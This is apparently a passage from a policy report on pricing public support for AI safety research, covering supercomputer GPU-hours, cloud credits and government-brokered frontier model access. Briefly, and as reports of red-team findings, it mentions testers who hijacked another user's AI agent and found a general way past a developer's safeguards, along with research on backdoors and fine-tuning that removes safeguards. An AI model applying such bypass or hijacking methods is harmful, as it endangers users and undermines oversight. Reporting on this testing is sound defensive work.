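British researchers can also apply to use supercomputers abroad. The UK belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European partnership that pools money for supercomputers, and DSIT says researchers and businesses already benefit from access to its machines. Computing time that a British safety team wins there counts as public support, but the UK funds only part of it.

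One of the largest of these machines is JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. The acknowledgements in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) illustrate how many public bodies can support a single allocation. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing provided the time on JUPITER. The European Commission, the German federal research ministry and a ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia supported the Gauss Centre and EuroHPC. The researchers also used a system in Bavaria funded by a state ministry, and had a cash grant from the European Research Council.

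The German and British wording differs for the same kind of help. The paper thanks the Gauss Centre for "funding this project by providing computing time", while UKRI offers computing time but tells applicants that no funding is available. An automated search for the word "funding" would therefore find the hours on JUPITER but might exclude those on Isambard-AI.

The word "alignment" in this paper's title refers to whether different models come to represent the world in similar ways. In AI safety, it means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. A keyword search for "alignment" would therefore add the paper's computing time to the safety total by mistake.

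France provides time on the national machine Jean Zay. The atomic-forces paper that used Isambard-AI also had an allocation on Jean Zay, under a scheme called Grand Challenge, and used two more British machines, ARCHER2 and Cambridge's CSD3. The acknowledgements give a reference number for the French allocation but no hours for any of the four machines. Papers like this can show which public schemes supported a project, and for safety research they sometimes record support that appears in no official list, as with Geodesic.

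## Turning computing hours into money

An award of 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI is worth about £2,300 if valued at the provider's extra electricity bill, £15,700 at its share of the machine's full public cost, or £40,000 at a fairly high commercial rent. All three valuations are reasonable, but they measure different things.

### Three prices for the same hour

Cost-based value is the cost of buying and running a machine divided by the hours it can supply over its life. It shows the public money spent to provide each hour. This is the natural way to value hours on a public supercomputer, because the government paid for the machine and nobody sells the hours.

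Market value is what a research team would pay a commercial seller for the same resource. It is the extra grant money the team would have needed to do the same work without the award. Comparing allocations with cash grants requires this price, though a team given the cash might have spent it on something else.

Marginal cost is what it costs the provider to serve one more user. On a machine that would otherwise sit idle, it is mostly electricity and a little staff time. It measures what an award cost, given that the machine already existed. It also comes closest to what a company gives up when it donates credits for servers with spare capacity. That amount may be far less than the value stated in the company's press release.

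Marginal cost is harder to interpret when a machine is full, as Isambard-AI is, because adding one project displaces another. The real cost of the added project is then whatever the displaced one would have produced. This opportunity cost does not appear on any invoice.

The three prices are nearly the same for AIRR's cloud pilot. The UK government gives companies credits to spend with commercial providers, so an extra award of £400,000 costs the government up to £400,000, less any bulk discount.

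The prices differ most when a total combines public machines with company gifts. Valuing public hours at cost and company credits at list price can make an hour from a company appear two or three times as valuable as an identical hour from the state. Either price is defensible, but the same one should apply to both.

### The XSEDE formula

The best-documented method for pricing public computing time comes from the Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment (XSEDE), NSF's national computing programme from 2011 to 2022 and the forerunner of ACCESS. NSF paid universities and other centres to buy and run supercomputers. Under a separate award, XSEDE handled applications for time on them and supported the users, who paid nothing.

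By 2019 the programme was allocating resources in more than half a dozen units. They included core-hours (a core is one of the processing units inside an ordinary computer chip), node-hours, GPU-hours and gigabytes of storage. Staff needed a way to compare the size of projects that used different machines, and XSEDE (2019) describes in its allocation procedures how they used dollars for this. The cost of one unit, D, is

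D = (purchase cost + running costs) / (N × 8,760 × L × X)

N is the number of nodes, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, L is the planned life of the machine in years, and X is the share of that time the machine is available. For a price per GPU-hour, N is the number of GPUs instead. The value of a project's support is the sum of R × D over all the resources it receives, where R is the amount of each resource. For example, 100,000 core-hours at 5 cents and 2,000 GPU-hours at $1 are worth $7,000 in total.

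X covers both downtime and time that goes to users outside the programme, since NSF might require a centre to offer only 80% of its machine through XSEDE. If NSF paid for the whole machine to get that 80%, it makes sense to spread the full cost over the hours offered through XSEDE. But if a university bought its own machine and offered a tenth of it to XSEDE, the formula would give a price ten times too high unless the costs were also cut to a tenth.

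XSEDE published money values for its awards years before it wrote down these procedures. In one spring round, during its first five-year award, it gave 150 projects 324 million computing hours and valued them at $16.2 million, or exactly five cents an hour. XSEDE probably used one flat price for the whole round, because separate prices for each machine would be unlikely to average exactly five cents. Applicants had asked for 917 million hours, which would have been worth about $46 million at the same price.

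In a later round, which began in July 2018, 145 teams received computing time worth $7.3 million, according to insideHPC's *XSEDE allocates $7.3M worth of computing time to U.S. Researchers*. This was less than half the value of the earlier round, for nearly the same number of teams. The teams may not have received less computing, since hours may have become cheaper. The announcement doesn't give the number of hours, so there is no way to check.

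XSEDE allocated an estimated $270 million of computing time in seven years. NSF spent less than that, about $257 million, on XSEDE itself over its whole life (Stewart, Costa and colleagues, 2023, *Use of accounting concepts to study research*). Someone who looked up only the XSEDE grants would have found the cost of running the scheme but not the cost of the machines.

### An hour on Isambard-AI

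The formula works well for Isambard-AI because most of the inputs are public. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* gives the purchase cost as £225 million. In April 2026, the minister Narayan told Parliament that the machine still had about 5,448 GPUs (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each GPU is joined to an ordinary processor in a "superchip".

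Running costs are less certain. TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* puts them at roughly £75 million over five years, which would bring the total to £300 million. *Status of UK AI Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025) gives the operator's own total as over £300 million for five years. The two totals are consistent, but they may share an origin.

A five-year life fits both figures. The remaining input, X, is an assumption. At 0.8, a fifth of the machine's theoretical time goes to maintenance, faults and gaps between jobs. The calculation is then

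- hours supplied: 5,448 × 8,760 × 5 × 0.8 = 190.9 million GPU-hours
- purchase cost only: £225 million / 190.9 million = £1.18 per GPU-hour
- purchase and running costs: £300 million / 190.9 million = £1.57 per GPU-hour

McIntosh-Smith values each superchip at around £25,000, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. At that price, the superchips account for about 71p of the hourly cost. Everything else in the purchase, such as the data centre, network, storage and cooling, accounts for about 47p, and running costs add 39p. The bulk price in the contract may well have been different.

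The full cost is fairly sensitive to the assumptions. It would fall to £1.40 an hour if X were 0.9 and rise to £2.10 if X were 0.6. A four-year life, with running costs of £15 million a year, gives £1.87, and a six-year life gives £1.38. The central estimate is £1.57, but the true figure probably lies between about £1.40 and £2.10.

The formula also ignores the cost of tying up £225 million of public money for five years, which would add about 15p an hour at an illustrative interest rate of 4%. It may overstate the hourly cost in another way, by assuming that nothing will have any value at the end of the five years. The data centre and its power supply could serve a later machine, in which case Isambard-AI's users should not bear their whole cost.

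The marginal cost of a GPU-hour is much lower. The site's 5-megawatt power supply comes to 0.92 kilowatts per GPU, so at 25p per kilowatt-hour, again an illustrative price, an hour's use would cost at most 23p. The true extra cost is lower still, because the machine uses a good deal of electricity even when idle. But the university pays a premium for renewable power, so its price per unit may be higher than average.

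Isambard-AI costs about £60 million a year in total, so each 1% of its working time costs about £600,000 a year, whatever the value of X. If AISI's unpublished share were 10%, for example, it would be worth about £6 million a year at cost.

### Comparison with commercial rents

The closest commercial equivalent of a GPU-hour on Isambard-AI is an hour on a rented Nvidia H100, since the GPU in each superchip belongs to the same generation. Commercial prices for the same chip can vary widely, depending on the seller, the length of the contract, and whether storage and a fast network between chips are included. The last two rows of the table use illustrative prices of £2 and £4 an hour to show how much this matters. A real count should use sellers' quotes from the month of the award.

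| Price used | Per GPU-hour | Gateway award of 10,000 hours | AI Open Access award of 1.4 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost (electricity only, upper estimate) | £0.23 | £2,300 | £320,000 |
| Purchase cost only | £1.18 | £11,800 | £1.65 million |
| Purchase and running costs | £1.57 | £15,700 | £2.2 million |
| Commercial rent, low illustration | £2.00 | £20,000 | £2.8 million |
| Commercial rent, high illustration | £4.00 | £40,000 | £5.6 million |

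The choice of price changes the estimated value of the largest award by more than £5 million. Market value exceeds the cost-based value whenever a comparable chip rents for more than £1.57 an hour. If rents fell below that, the government could, on paper, have bought the same hours for less than it spent producing them. But a commercial seller might not have had thousands of connected GPUs available at once, which some projects need.

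The government values start-ups' access to AIRR at around £20 million a year, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. At £1.57 an hour, this would be 12.7 million GPU-hours, or a third of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year with X at 0.8, which seems like a lot for one track. If the £20 million instead covers only the six start-ups named in the first announcement, with the maximum of 1 million hours each, the implied price is £3.33 an hour. This looks more like a market price than a cost, but the number of companies and the size of their awards could easily be different.

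The hourly price also affects how much companies must spend under the subsidy caps. Suppose a small firm won the minimum AI Open Access award of 50,000 hours for a feasibility study, where the UK government capped the subsidy at 70% of project costs. At £1.57 an hour, the award is worth £78,600, so the firm must spend at least £33,700 of its own money on the project. At £4 an hour, the award is worth £200,000 and the firm must spend at least £85,700. The call doesn't state an hourly price, but UKRI must be using one, and publishing it would give everyone else a standard figure.

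### Putting unlike chips on one scale

XSEDE's predecessors had to convert hours between different machines as soon as they had a second supercomputer, and their solution from the 1980s was still in use in 2019. They defined a "normalized unit" as one processor-hour on a Cray X-MP, a supercomputer of that time. The Cray X-MP could do 191 million calculations per second on LINPACK, a standard test of how fast a machine solves large systems of linear equations.

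Every later machine got a weighting factor:

weighting factor = LINPACK speed / (number of processors × 191 million per second)

To move an allocation from machine A to machine B, staff multiplied the hours by A's factor and divided by B's. Ranger, a 2008 machine in Texas, had an agreed factor of 33.1, and Comet, a 2015 machine in California, had a factor of 133. So 100,000 hours on Ranger were equivalent to about 24,900 on Comet.

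XSEDE knew that a single test such as LINPACK couldn't represent every program. If researchers measured their own software's relative speed on both machines, staff would use that ratio instead. Centres could also propose a different factor if LINPACK was misleading for their machine.

LINPACK is an especially poor guide to AI performance. It uses very precise arithmetic, while AI models usually work well with less precise numbers, which modern GPUs handle far faster. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* gives Isambard-AI's speed as around 200 petaflops for traditional scientific computing and over 21 exaflops (21,000 petaflops) for AI, about a hundred times higher. Two machines with the same LINPACK score could therefore differ greatly in their usefulness to a safety team that trains language models.

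ACCESS has a newer common unit, the credit, which researchers exchange for time on particular machines. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* sets a fixed rate for each machine. One credit is worth roughly one core-hour or one gigabyte of storage, and a GPU-hour takes more credits. For its statistics, ACCESS defines the unit exactly, as one processor-hour on Expanse, a machine in San Diego.

Converting computing hours into money by speed can give a different answer from converting them by cost. If two machines cost the same to buy and run, an hour on either has the same cost-based value, but if one is twice as fast, it gives the researcher twice the computing. A count based on cost therefore measures public spending correctly, but it makes a team on an inefficient machine look as well supported as a team on a modern one, even though the support made less research possible.

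For AI safety, the most useful common unit is probably the H100-hour that Technopolis used in its forecast of British demand. Conversion factors should come from tests of the work that safety teams do, such as running or training a language model. Zenith's AMD chips need their own conversion factor and cost per hour, since £1.57 applies only to Isambard-AI.

### Why a price goes out of date

XSEDE's five-cent figure was for an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, so it can't be used for GPU-hours. It would be a poor guide even for core-hours today. By the weighting factors, an hour on Comet did four times as much work as an hour on Ranger, which was seven years older, but a fixed price per hour would have valued the two equally.

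Isambard-AI will have the same problem within its lifetime. The formula spreads the cost evenly, so an hour in 2030 has the same price as an hour in 2025. By 2030, however, several newer generations of chips will be available. Commercial rents for old chips tend to fall as better ones arrive, although a shortage can push rents back up.

One solution is to charge more of the purchase cost to the early years. A standard accounting method, the sum of the years' digits, spreads the purchase cost over a five-year life by charging 5/15 in the first year, 4/15 in the second, and so on down to 1/15 in the last. An hour on Isambard-AI would then cost £2.36 in the first year and £0.79 in the fifth, including running costs. The five-year total would still be £300 million, but a safety project in the first year would appear to get three times as much support as an identical one in the fifth. That might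 fairly reflect how scarce such chips were.

*Evaluating Return on Investment for Cyberinfrastructure* (Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues, 2024), a study of XSEDE, uses a simpler approach. It divides the total cost of each machine evenly over the months in which the national research community could use it, leaving out the early testing period and assuming 60 months for new machines. This is good enough for an annual total, but it can't be used to price a single project because it doesn't count computing hours.

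A count that records hours, chip and date alongside the money can be repriced later. XSEDE's 324 million hours can still be valued another way today, although the $16.2 million figure is long out of date. The $7.3 million figure from 2018 can't be revalued like this.

### Hours awarded and hours used

The price also has to be applied to the right number of hours, because a project can use far more or less computing time than it was awarded. Quarterly reports from ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer, show both cases. In the first quarter of 2026, project e786 used 3,111 compute units against an allocation of 28,168, or 11% (ARCHER2, 2026). In the next quarter, ARCHER2 recorded 37,341 units used against 28,197 allocated, or 132%.

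ARCHER2 calculates a quarter's allocation by assuming that each project uses its award at a steady rate. Research teams rarely do this. They may spend months preparing data or fixing code and then run everything at once. Project e786 did not waste its computing time in the winter or break the rules in the spring, and over the two quarters together it used 72% of its allocation. A project's use should be compared with its allocation over the whole life of the award.

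Use and charges can also differ. Another project on ARCHER2, e787, used 74,898 units in the second quarter but was charged for only 70,205. The service doesn't charge for jobs in its low-priority queue or for jobs run while charging is switched off. A count of support should include the free units, since the researchers still received the computing.

An award may also arrive in stages. ACCESS issues half of a project's credits at the start and the other half only after a progress report. If a team never files the report, a list of awards will show twice the credits the team could have used. ACCESS records allocated and used amounts separately.

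The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* gives GPU-hours for a few projects on Isambard-AI. A project on financial forecasting used 50,000 GPU-hours, which cost about £79,000 at £1.57 each. A team that teaches AI to understand human movement had used 180,000 hours, or £283,000, and one that builds language models for British languages had used more than half a million, or at least £786,000. The dementia company Prima Mente had access to 1 million hours, but that is the amount awarded, not the amount used. The page also features two safety projects, AISI's study of data poisoning and Geodesic's work on stories about AI, but gives no hours for either.

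Used hours and an hourly price can be checked against a machine's total cost. If a count priced every project on Isambard-AI in a year, the values should add up to about £60 million, the machine's annual cost. If the price assumed 80% availability but the real figure was 70%, the projects would add up to only £52.5 million, leaving £7.5 million of public money not assigned to any project. Whoever does the count can raise the hourly price to cover the gap or report it separately as unused capacity, but shouldn't leave it out.

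### What the XSEDE study compared with market prices

Snapp-Childs and colleagues write that XSEDE delivered its services for a third to a half of what commercial providers would charge. That result isn't about computing time, so it would be a mistake to double or triple the £1.57 to get a market value for Isambard-AI.

Earlier work, including the study by Stewart and colleagues, covers what XSEDE did with its own budget of a little over $20 million a year. XSEDE trained researchers, answered their questions, lent them expert programmers, managed applications and protected the network. NSF paid for the supercomputers through separate awards to the centres that ran them, so neither the cost nor the value in that work includes the machines.

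Stewart and colleagues counted how much of each service XSEDE delivered between 2014 and 2021 and multiplied it by a market price. For their cautious estimate, they priced supercomputing training at the hourly rate for Microsoft Excel training. For the estimate they considered more realistic, they used the price of courses on Red Hat's Linux system, which are about as advanced as XSEDE's. When a service had no commercial equivalent, they surveyed its recipients. For instance, they asked computing centres how much of their own staff's time they would have needed without XSEDE, and valued that time at XSEDE's average salary and benefits.

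The value came to 1.87 times the cost in the cautious version and 3.24 times in the other, hence the range of "a third to a half". The method is careful, but much of it depends on what users and centres, who had an interest in keeping a free service, said they would have done. The researchers also had ties to XSEDE, and David Hart, a co-author of both studies, co-wrote its allocation procedures. Snapp-Childs and colleagues say openly that a quick, reasonable answer about XSEDE's financial effectiveness was critical to its renewal.

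About the machines themselves, Snapp-Childs and colleagues say only that similar analyses found university-run supercomputers far cheaper than commercial clouds, which supports the general expectation that market value exceeds cost. They don't give a ratio for 2026 GPUs. That ratio would depend on how busy a machine is, since an idle supercomputer costs nearly as much as a full one.

The study is still useful for valuing human help, such as the specialists PSC assigns to NAIRR projects or the engineers the Hartree Centre lends to cloud users. Staff time multiplied by salary gives a reasonable minimum estimate of the value of that support, which belongs on a separate line from the GPU-hours.

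### US rules on gifts of computing

Some federal grants require American universities and nonprofits to match part of the funding with resources from elsewhere. A federal regulation, 2 CFR 200.306, governs what they may count and how they value donations. They must document the fair market value of goods and services donated by third parties, and they can't value loaned equipment at more than a fair rent. The regulation has no special rule for GPU-hours or cloud credits, but a fair rent seems the closest fit for time on somebody else's machine.

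The regulation generally doesn't let a university count anything the federal government has already paid for under another award, and the same gift can't count towards two federal grants. A team could therefore probably use Microsoft's donated credits as a match, if the credits met the other conditions, but not free hours on DeltaAI, because NSF paid for the machine.

A different rule, ASU 2020-07, applies to the published accounts of American nonprofits, including private universities. The Financial Accounting Standards Board issued it in 2020. A nonprofit must show gifts in kind on a separate line from gifts of money and break them down by type. For each type, it must explain whether it used or sold the gifts, which programmes used them, what restrictions the donor set, and how it valued them. These gifts can include the use of equipment as well as equipment itself.

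ASU 2020-07 changed what nonprofits have to disclose about gifts, not how they value them. Nonprofits already had to record gifts at fair value, which is based on market prices rather than the donor's cost. The fair value of cloud credits may be lower than their list price. If most customers get a 30% discount, $1 million in credits at list price might have a fair value of $700,000.

Neither rule binds anyone adding up public support for AI safety, and both would give a market value when a cost-based value may be more useful. But the duty to explain the valuation is worth copying. An entry for a Gateway award might read, "10,000 GPU-hours were awarded on Isambard-AI and 7,000 were used in late 2026. The hours used were worth £11,000 at £1.57 an hour, assuming a five-year life and 80% availability for the machine."

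## Frontier model access arranged by governments and how to value it

Access to an AI model can be harder to price than computing time, because some of the most useful kinds aren't for sale. Using a model through its public API has a published price per token, but no customer can buy the access of a government tester who gets the same model a month before launch with its safeguards switched off. Anyone counting model access as public support therefore has to record what each researcher could do with the model before putting a value on the access.

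### The forms of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a researcher can send the model text and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings or lets the researcher fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). With white-box access, the researcher can see and change everything, including the activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers while it runs).

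| Form of access | Safety research it permits | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | Searching for inputs that get past safeguards, testing for dangerous abilities | Yes, per token |
| Fine-tuning | Checking whether more training removes safeguards or brings out hidden abilities | For some models |
| A version without safeguards | Telling a model that refuses from one that doesn't know how | No |
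| A view of activations | Looking for internal signs of deception, finding what causes a behaviour | Not for closed models |
| Use before release | Finding dangers before the public has the model | No |

The table leaves out API credits because they are a way to pay for access, not a separate form of it. A team with $10,000 in credits can usually do only what any customer with $10,000 can do.

Ordinary customer access is not enough for a lot of safety research. A customer's requests pass through the developer's filters, which can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Even with the filters off, a tester can try only a tiny part of all possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

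Fine-tuning gives a better idea of the worst a model could do. If a few hundred examples are enough to make it help with a cyberattack, the model already had the ability. Access to activations lets researchers look for internal patterns that go with lying, for example, and alter them to see whether the answers change. Developers have reasons to be careful with both kinds of access. An outsider who can see enough of a model's internal numbers may be able to work out its design or, in extreme cases, recover some of its weights.

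The value of access also depends on how long testers have it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. Charnock and colleagues expect testers with three weeks or less to find mostly obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

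### Credits for outside researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main public scheme that gives outside researchers access to closed models. OpenAI's offer of up to $1 million for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts is less than 2% of the $57.25 million in contributions for which NAIRR's private partners gave a dollar figure. Anthropic's offer has no stated dollar value and is for 10 researchers working on climate change, so it does not count towards a safety total.

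Microsoft's $20 million in cloud credits may matter more than either. NSF lists OpenAI's models among what researchers can use on Microsoft's cloud, so a safety team could spend the credits on model access, computing or both. A count should split the credits by what the team bought, which only Microsoft or the team would know.

Researchers can use open models directly through the NAIRR website without an award, but API access to certain models requires the same application as computing time, according to an NSF brochure. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues still listed OpenAI and Anthropic as current providers, along with Groq and SambaCloud. Their examples of suitable projects included testing existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust", which describes a good deal of safety research.

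Not all of the OpenAI access went to safety. Bates describes a University of Michigan project that used OpenAI's models, with cloud time from Nvidia and Microsoft, to search for energy-storage materials. This is hard to fit under safety, evaluations or societal impacts. OpenAI may have given more than NSF lists, the team may have reached the models through Microsoft, or the condition on topics may have been applied loosely. Anyone counting this support can't assume that every NAIRR project with OpenAI access is a safety project, or that all such access was part of the $1 million.

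### Agreements with government testers

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. According to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*, the agreements gave the institute early access to major new models and allowed joint research on how to test them. Anthropic was already sharing some models with the institute's British counterpart, AISI.

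The American institute has since changed its name twice, so a search for any one of its names will miss part of the record. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Governments have been given access that credits can't buy. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models. Anthropic let the US and UK governments test its Claude models at several stages of development, along with the classifier it uses to detect attacks.

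The testers found serious problems. OpenAI's engineers had thought two flaws in one of the company's agents were useless to an attacker, but American researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique and could then take over another user's agent half the time. Government testers also found a general method of getting past Anthropic's safeguards, which was so effective that the company rebuilt the system instead of patching it.

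OpenAI and Anthropic supplied access, and the governments supplied expert labour that a company would otherwise have to hire. Recording the access as a gift without mentioning this labour would be misleading. The testers' salaries are already in the two institutes' budgets, so an ordinary spending count will include them.

### Whether outside researchers benefit

An agreement between a company and a government institute doesn't give a university team access to the company's models. The developer has chosen to trust particular officials with an unreleased model, and sharing it with a third party would increase the risk of a leak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) observes that third-party access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to the API. It gives the two governments' tests as examples of deeper access, and separately lists the pilots in which the nonprofits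 METR and Apollo Research worked directly with companies.

The accounts in CyberScoop and Axios mention no case in which CAISI or AISI passed its access on to outside researchers. Two known projects come fairly close. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute jointly studied how data poisoning affects what models learn, but this doesn't show that the Turing's researchers could use an unreleased Claude model. Geodesic Research received computing time from AISI, but its API credits came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

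A count of support for outside researchers should exclude the access given to testers at the institutes. Outsiders benefit from that access indirectly, because they can read what the institutes publish and everyone can use a safer model. If the total is meant to include the government's own safety research, it should list the testers' access on a separate line.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This newer arrangement is harder to classify. The government helped bring it about, and the auditors will presumably need deep access, but they will be doing paid work for the companies, not research supported by a public body.

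### Proposals for public budgets to buy model access

Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, anticipated this gap in 2022, before NAIRR existed. Their paper, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, predicted that developers would keep more and more of their best models behind APIs, partly to make money from them and partly to prevent misuse. Academics with plenty of computing time would then be unable to study the models that mattered most.

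One proposal is for NAIRR to build a platform for research on large models, let researchers spend their computing budgets on models that other organisations host, and look for ways to persuade companies to take part. GovAI's *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings* made the same case to the task force that designed NAIRR. It also proposed extra review for anyone who wanted a very large amount of computing.

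Cost was a large part of the argument. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in the language model GPT-3 had needed about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers, each roughly 20 tokens long. This would cost $24 at OpenAI's 2022 price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. They rounded the figure up to $100 to be safe and calculated that $9.5 million would fund five such studies for each of about 19,000 American doctoral students in AI. Training one large model, DeepMind's Gopher, had cost about the same.

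They expected private companies to be the hardest to persuade, and suggested that NAIRR could offer to pay them or promise strong security. NAIRR could also require researchers to apply separately for models with a high potential for misuse, and watch for suspicious activity.

NAIRR has partly adopted this by letting applicants request tokens or credits as well as GPU-hours. But most of the model access is donated, so researchers are mostly limited to what companies choose to offer. CloudBank, an NSF-funded service that manages researchers' use of commercial clouds, may be an exception, since those clouds also sell access to models. Britain's AIRR awards GPU-hours or cloud credits but has no route specifically for model access.

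GovAI's second recommendation would also make counting much easier. If a public fund bought API access, the cost would be the amount it paid, and the support would clearly come from the fund. But a fund can only buy what developers sell, and they don't generally sell access to a closed model's activations.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The US government already funds access to the internals of open models. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs large open models and lets researchers inspect and change their internal calculations. NDIF also uses computing time on DeltaAI.

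Anyone can download an open model, but a large one is hard to run. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 530 billion parameters, which takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory. A team would need 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each just to load it, and would then have to write code to spread the experiment across them.

Access to models affects what researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers on the inner workings of AI models. Of those published since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets about 25%. Better open models were available, so the team suspects that part of the problem was the difficulty of running them.

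With NDIF, a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer using a free program called NNsight. The experiment might change three numbers in layer 16 of the model and record how its answer changes. NNsight turns the experiment into a small file and sends it to a server where the model is already running. The server makes the changes during the model's normal calculation and sends back only the results the researcher asked to keep.

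Several researchers can use the same copy of the model at once, which makes NDIF a good test of the pricing methods. Suppose 20 teams each need a model that occupies 16 GPUs to be available for a 40-hour week. They would use 12,800 GPU-hours if they each ran their own copy, but only 640 if they shared one. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the service costs $1,280 to provide but saves the teams $25,600. The real saving would be smaller, because the teams would have to queue for a shared copy and would switch off their own copies when they weren't using them.

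The grant is cash, so an ordinary spending count already includes it. The time on DeltaAI is in-kind support and needs its own entry. The grant and the computing time together provide the access that researchers receive from NDIF, so adding the value of that access would count the same support twice.

NDIF gives free access to anyone who registers, and its models include versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* counts over 100 universities and labs but doesn't report how much computing they use. The service becomes more valuable for safety research as open models catch up with closed ones. In July 2026, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 matched or beat leading American models on at least one independent test, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

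In principle, the same method could work for closed models. Bau Lab, the Northeastern group behind NDIF, describes NNsight as a way to probe a large model without holding its weights. A developer could run the software on its own servers and let approved researchers send in experiments. The developer would still have to worry about how much the researchers could work out from the results.

### How the US government influences access to restricted models

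In 2026 the US government became much more involved in deciding who can use the most capable models. On 2 June an executive order set up a voluntary scheme giving the government access to some models before anyone else. Tom's Hardware reports that the order sought 30 days of access and provided for "trusted partners", organisations that would get a model before the public. An earlier draft would have made the scheme mandatory.

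Ten days later the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic cut off every customer because complying any other way would have been difficult. It restored access after weeks of negotiations. Until then, no safety team anywhere with credits for Fable 5 could have used them on that model.

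In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the partners that receive their restricted cybersecurity models. Quartz (2026), summarising the report, describes a central body within a new programme called Gold Eagle that would decide which partners get access to new models. The White House disputed this. The Next Web quotes an official as saying that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is "voluntary".

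Both accounts could be partly true. No law requires a company to submit its partner list, but a company might not feel free to refuse just after having to withdraw two models from all its customers for weeks. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and the public can't check the terms. The White House finished its framework for the scheme in August but didn't reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that leading companies agreed to the framework, and that the list of trusted partners and the thresholds for including a model were still not public. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

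The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but as RUSI points out, it does so under published articles of the AI Act. Anyone can look up what the office may ask for and when, whereas the American scheme uses a classified threshold.

American policy also affects British access. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release. It reversed the request in October 2026, according to a newspaper report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). An entry for AISI's access should therefore be based on which models it received and when, because an agreement from an earlier year doesn't prove that access continued.

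Approving a partner list doesn't count as support for safety research. If a government added a university safety team to a list and the team got a model it could not otherwise have used, that would be brokered access. But the partners in these accounts mostly seem to be companies looking for flaws in their own software. Without a published list there is nothing to count, so the entry should be zero for now, with a note.

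### Pricing API credits

The dollar amount attached to credits is the list price, which can be well above what a large customer would pay or what the access costs the developer.

A study might make 100,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards. If each attempt sends 800 tokens and gets back 400, the study uses 80 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens. At the prices in NAIRR's sample request, $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, it costs $400 plus $600, or $1,000.

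A study of AI agents can cost far more, because an agent works through a task in many steps and its software usually sends the whole history back to the model at each one. Suppose a team tests an agent on 500 tasks, 10 times each, and every run uses 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. The input would cost $50,000 and the output $7,500.

For illustration, the table assumes a 50% discount and a marginal cost of 20% of the list price. Developers often charge less for jobs that can wait and for text the model has recently processed, but they generally don't publish what it costs them to serve a token.

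| What the credits pay for | List price | Discounted price | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of 100,000 attacks | $1,000 | $500 | $200 |
| Study of 5,000 agent runs | $57,500 | $28,750 | $11,500 |
| OpenAI's full NAIRR offer for safety and related research | $1 million | $500,000 | $200,000 |

The discounted price is the best estimate of market value if the team could have obtained the discount. A university with a small account might have paid the full price. Unused credits have no marginal cost.

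Valuing support at cost, which worked well for Isambard-AI, is much less practical for model access. It would require dividing the cost of training and running the model by all the tokens it will ever produce, and outsiders know neither figure with any confidence. A table that lists credits beside public GPU-hours may therefore have to use market prices for both, even if the GPU-hours also appear at cost elsewhere.

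Token prices go out of date even faster than prices for computing time. At the 2022 price that Anderljung and colleagues used, the study of 100,000 attacks would have cost $7,200. The later price is lower and buys a much better model. But the number of tokens in a typical study can also grow, as the agent example shows. OpenAI's $1 million would pay for 1,000 studies like the attack study but only 17 like the agent study. An entry should therefore give the model, the dates and the number of tokens as well as the dollars.

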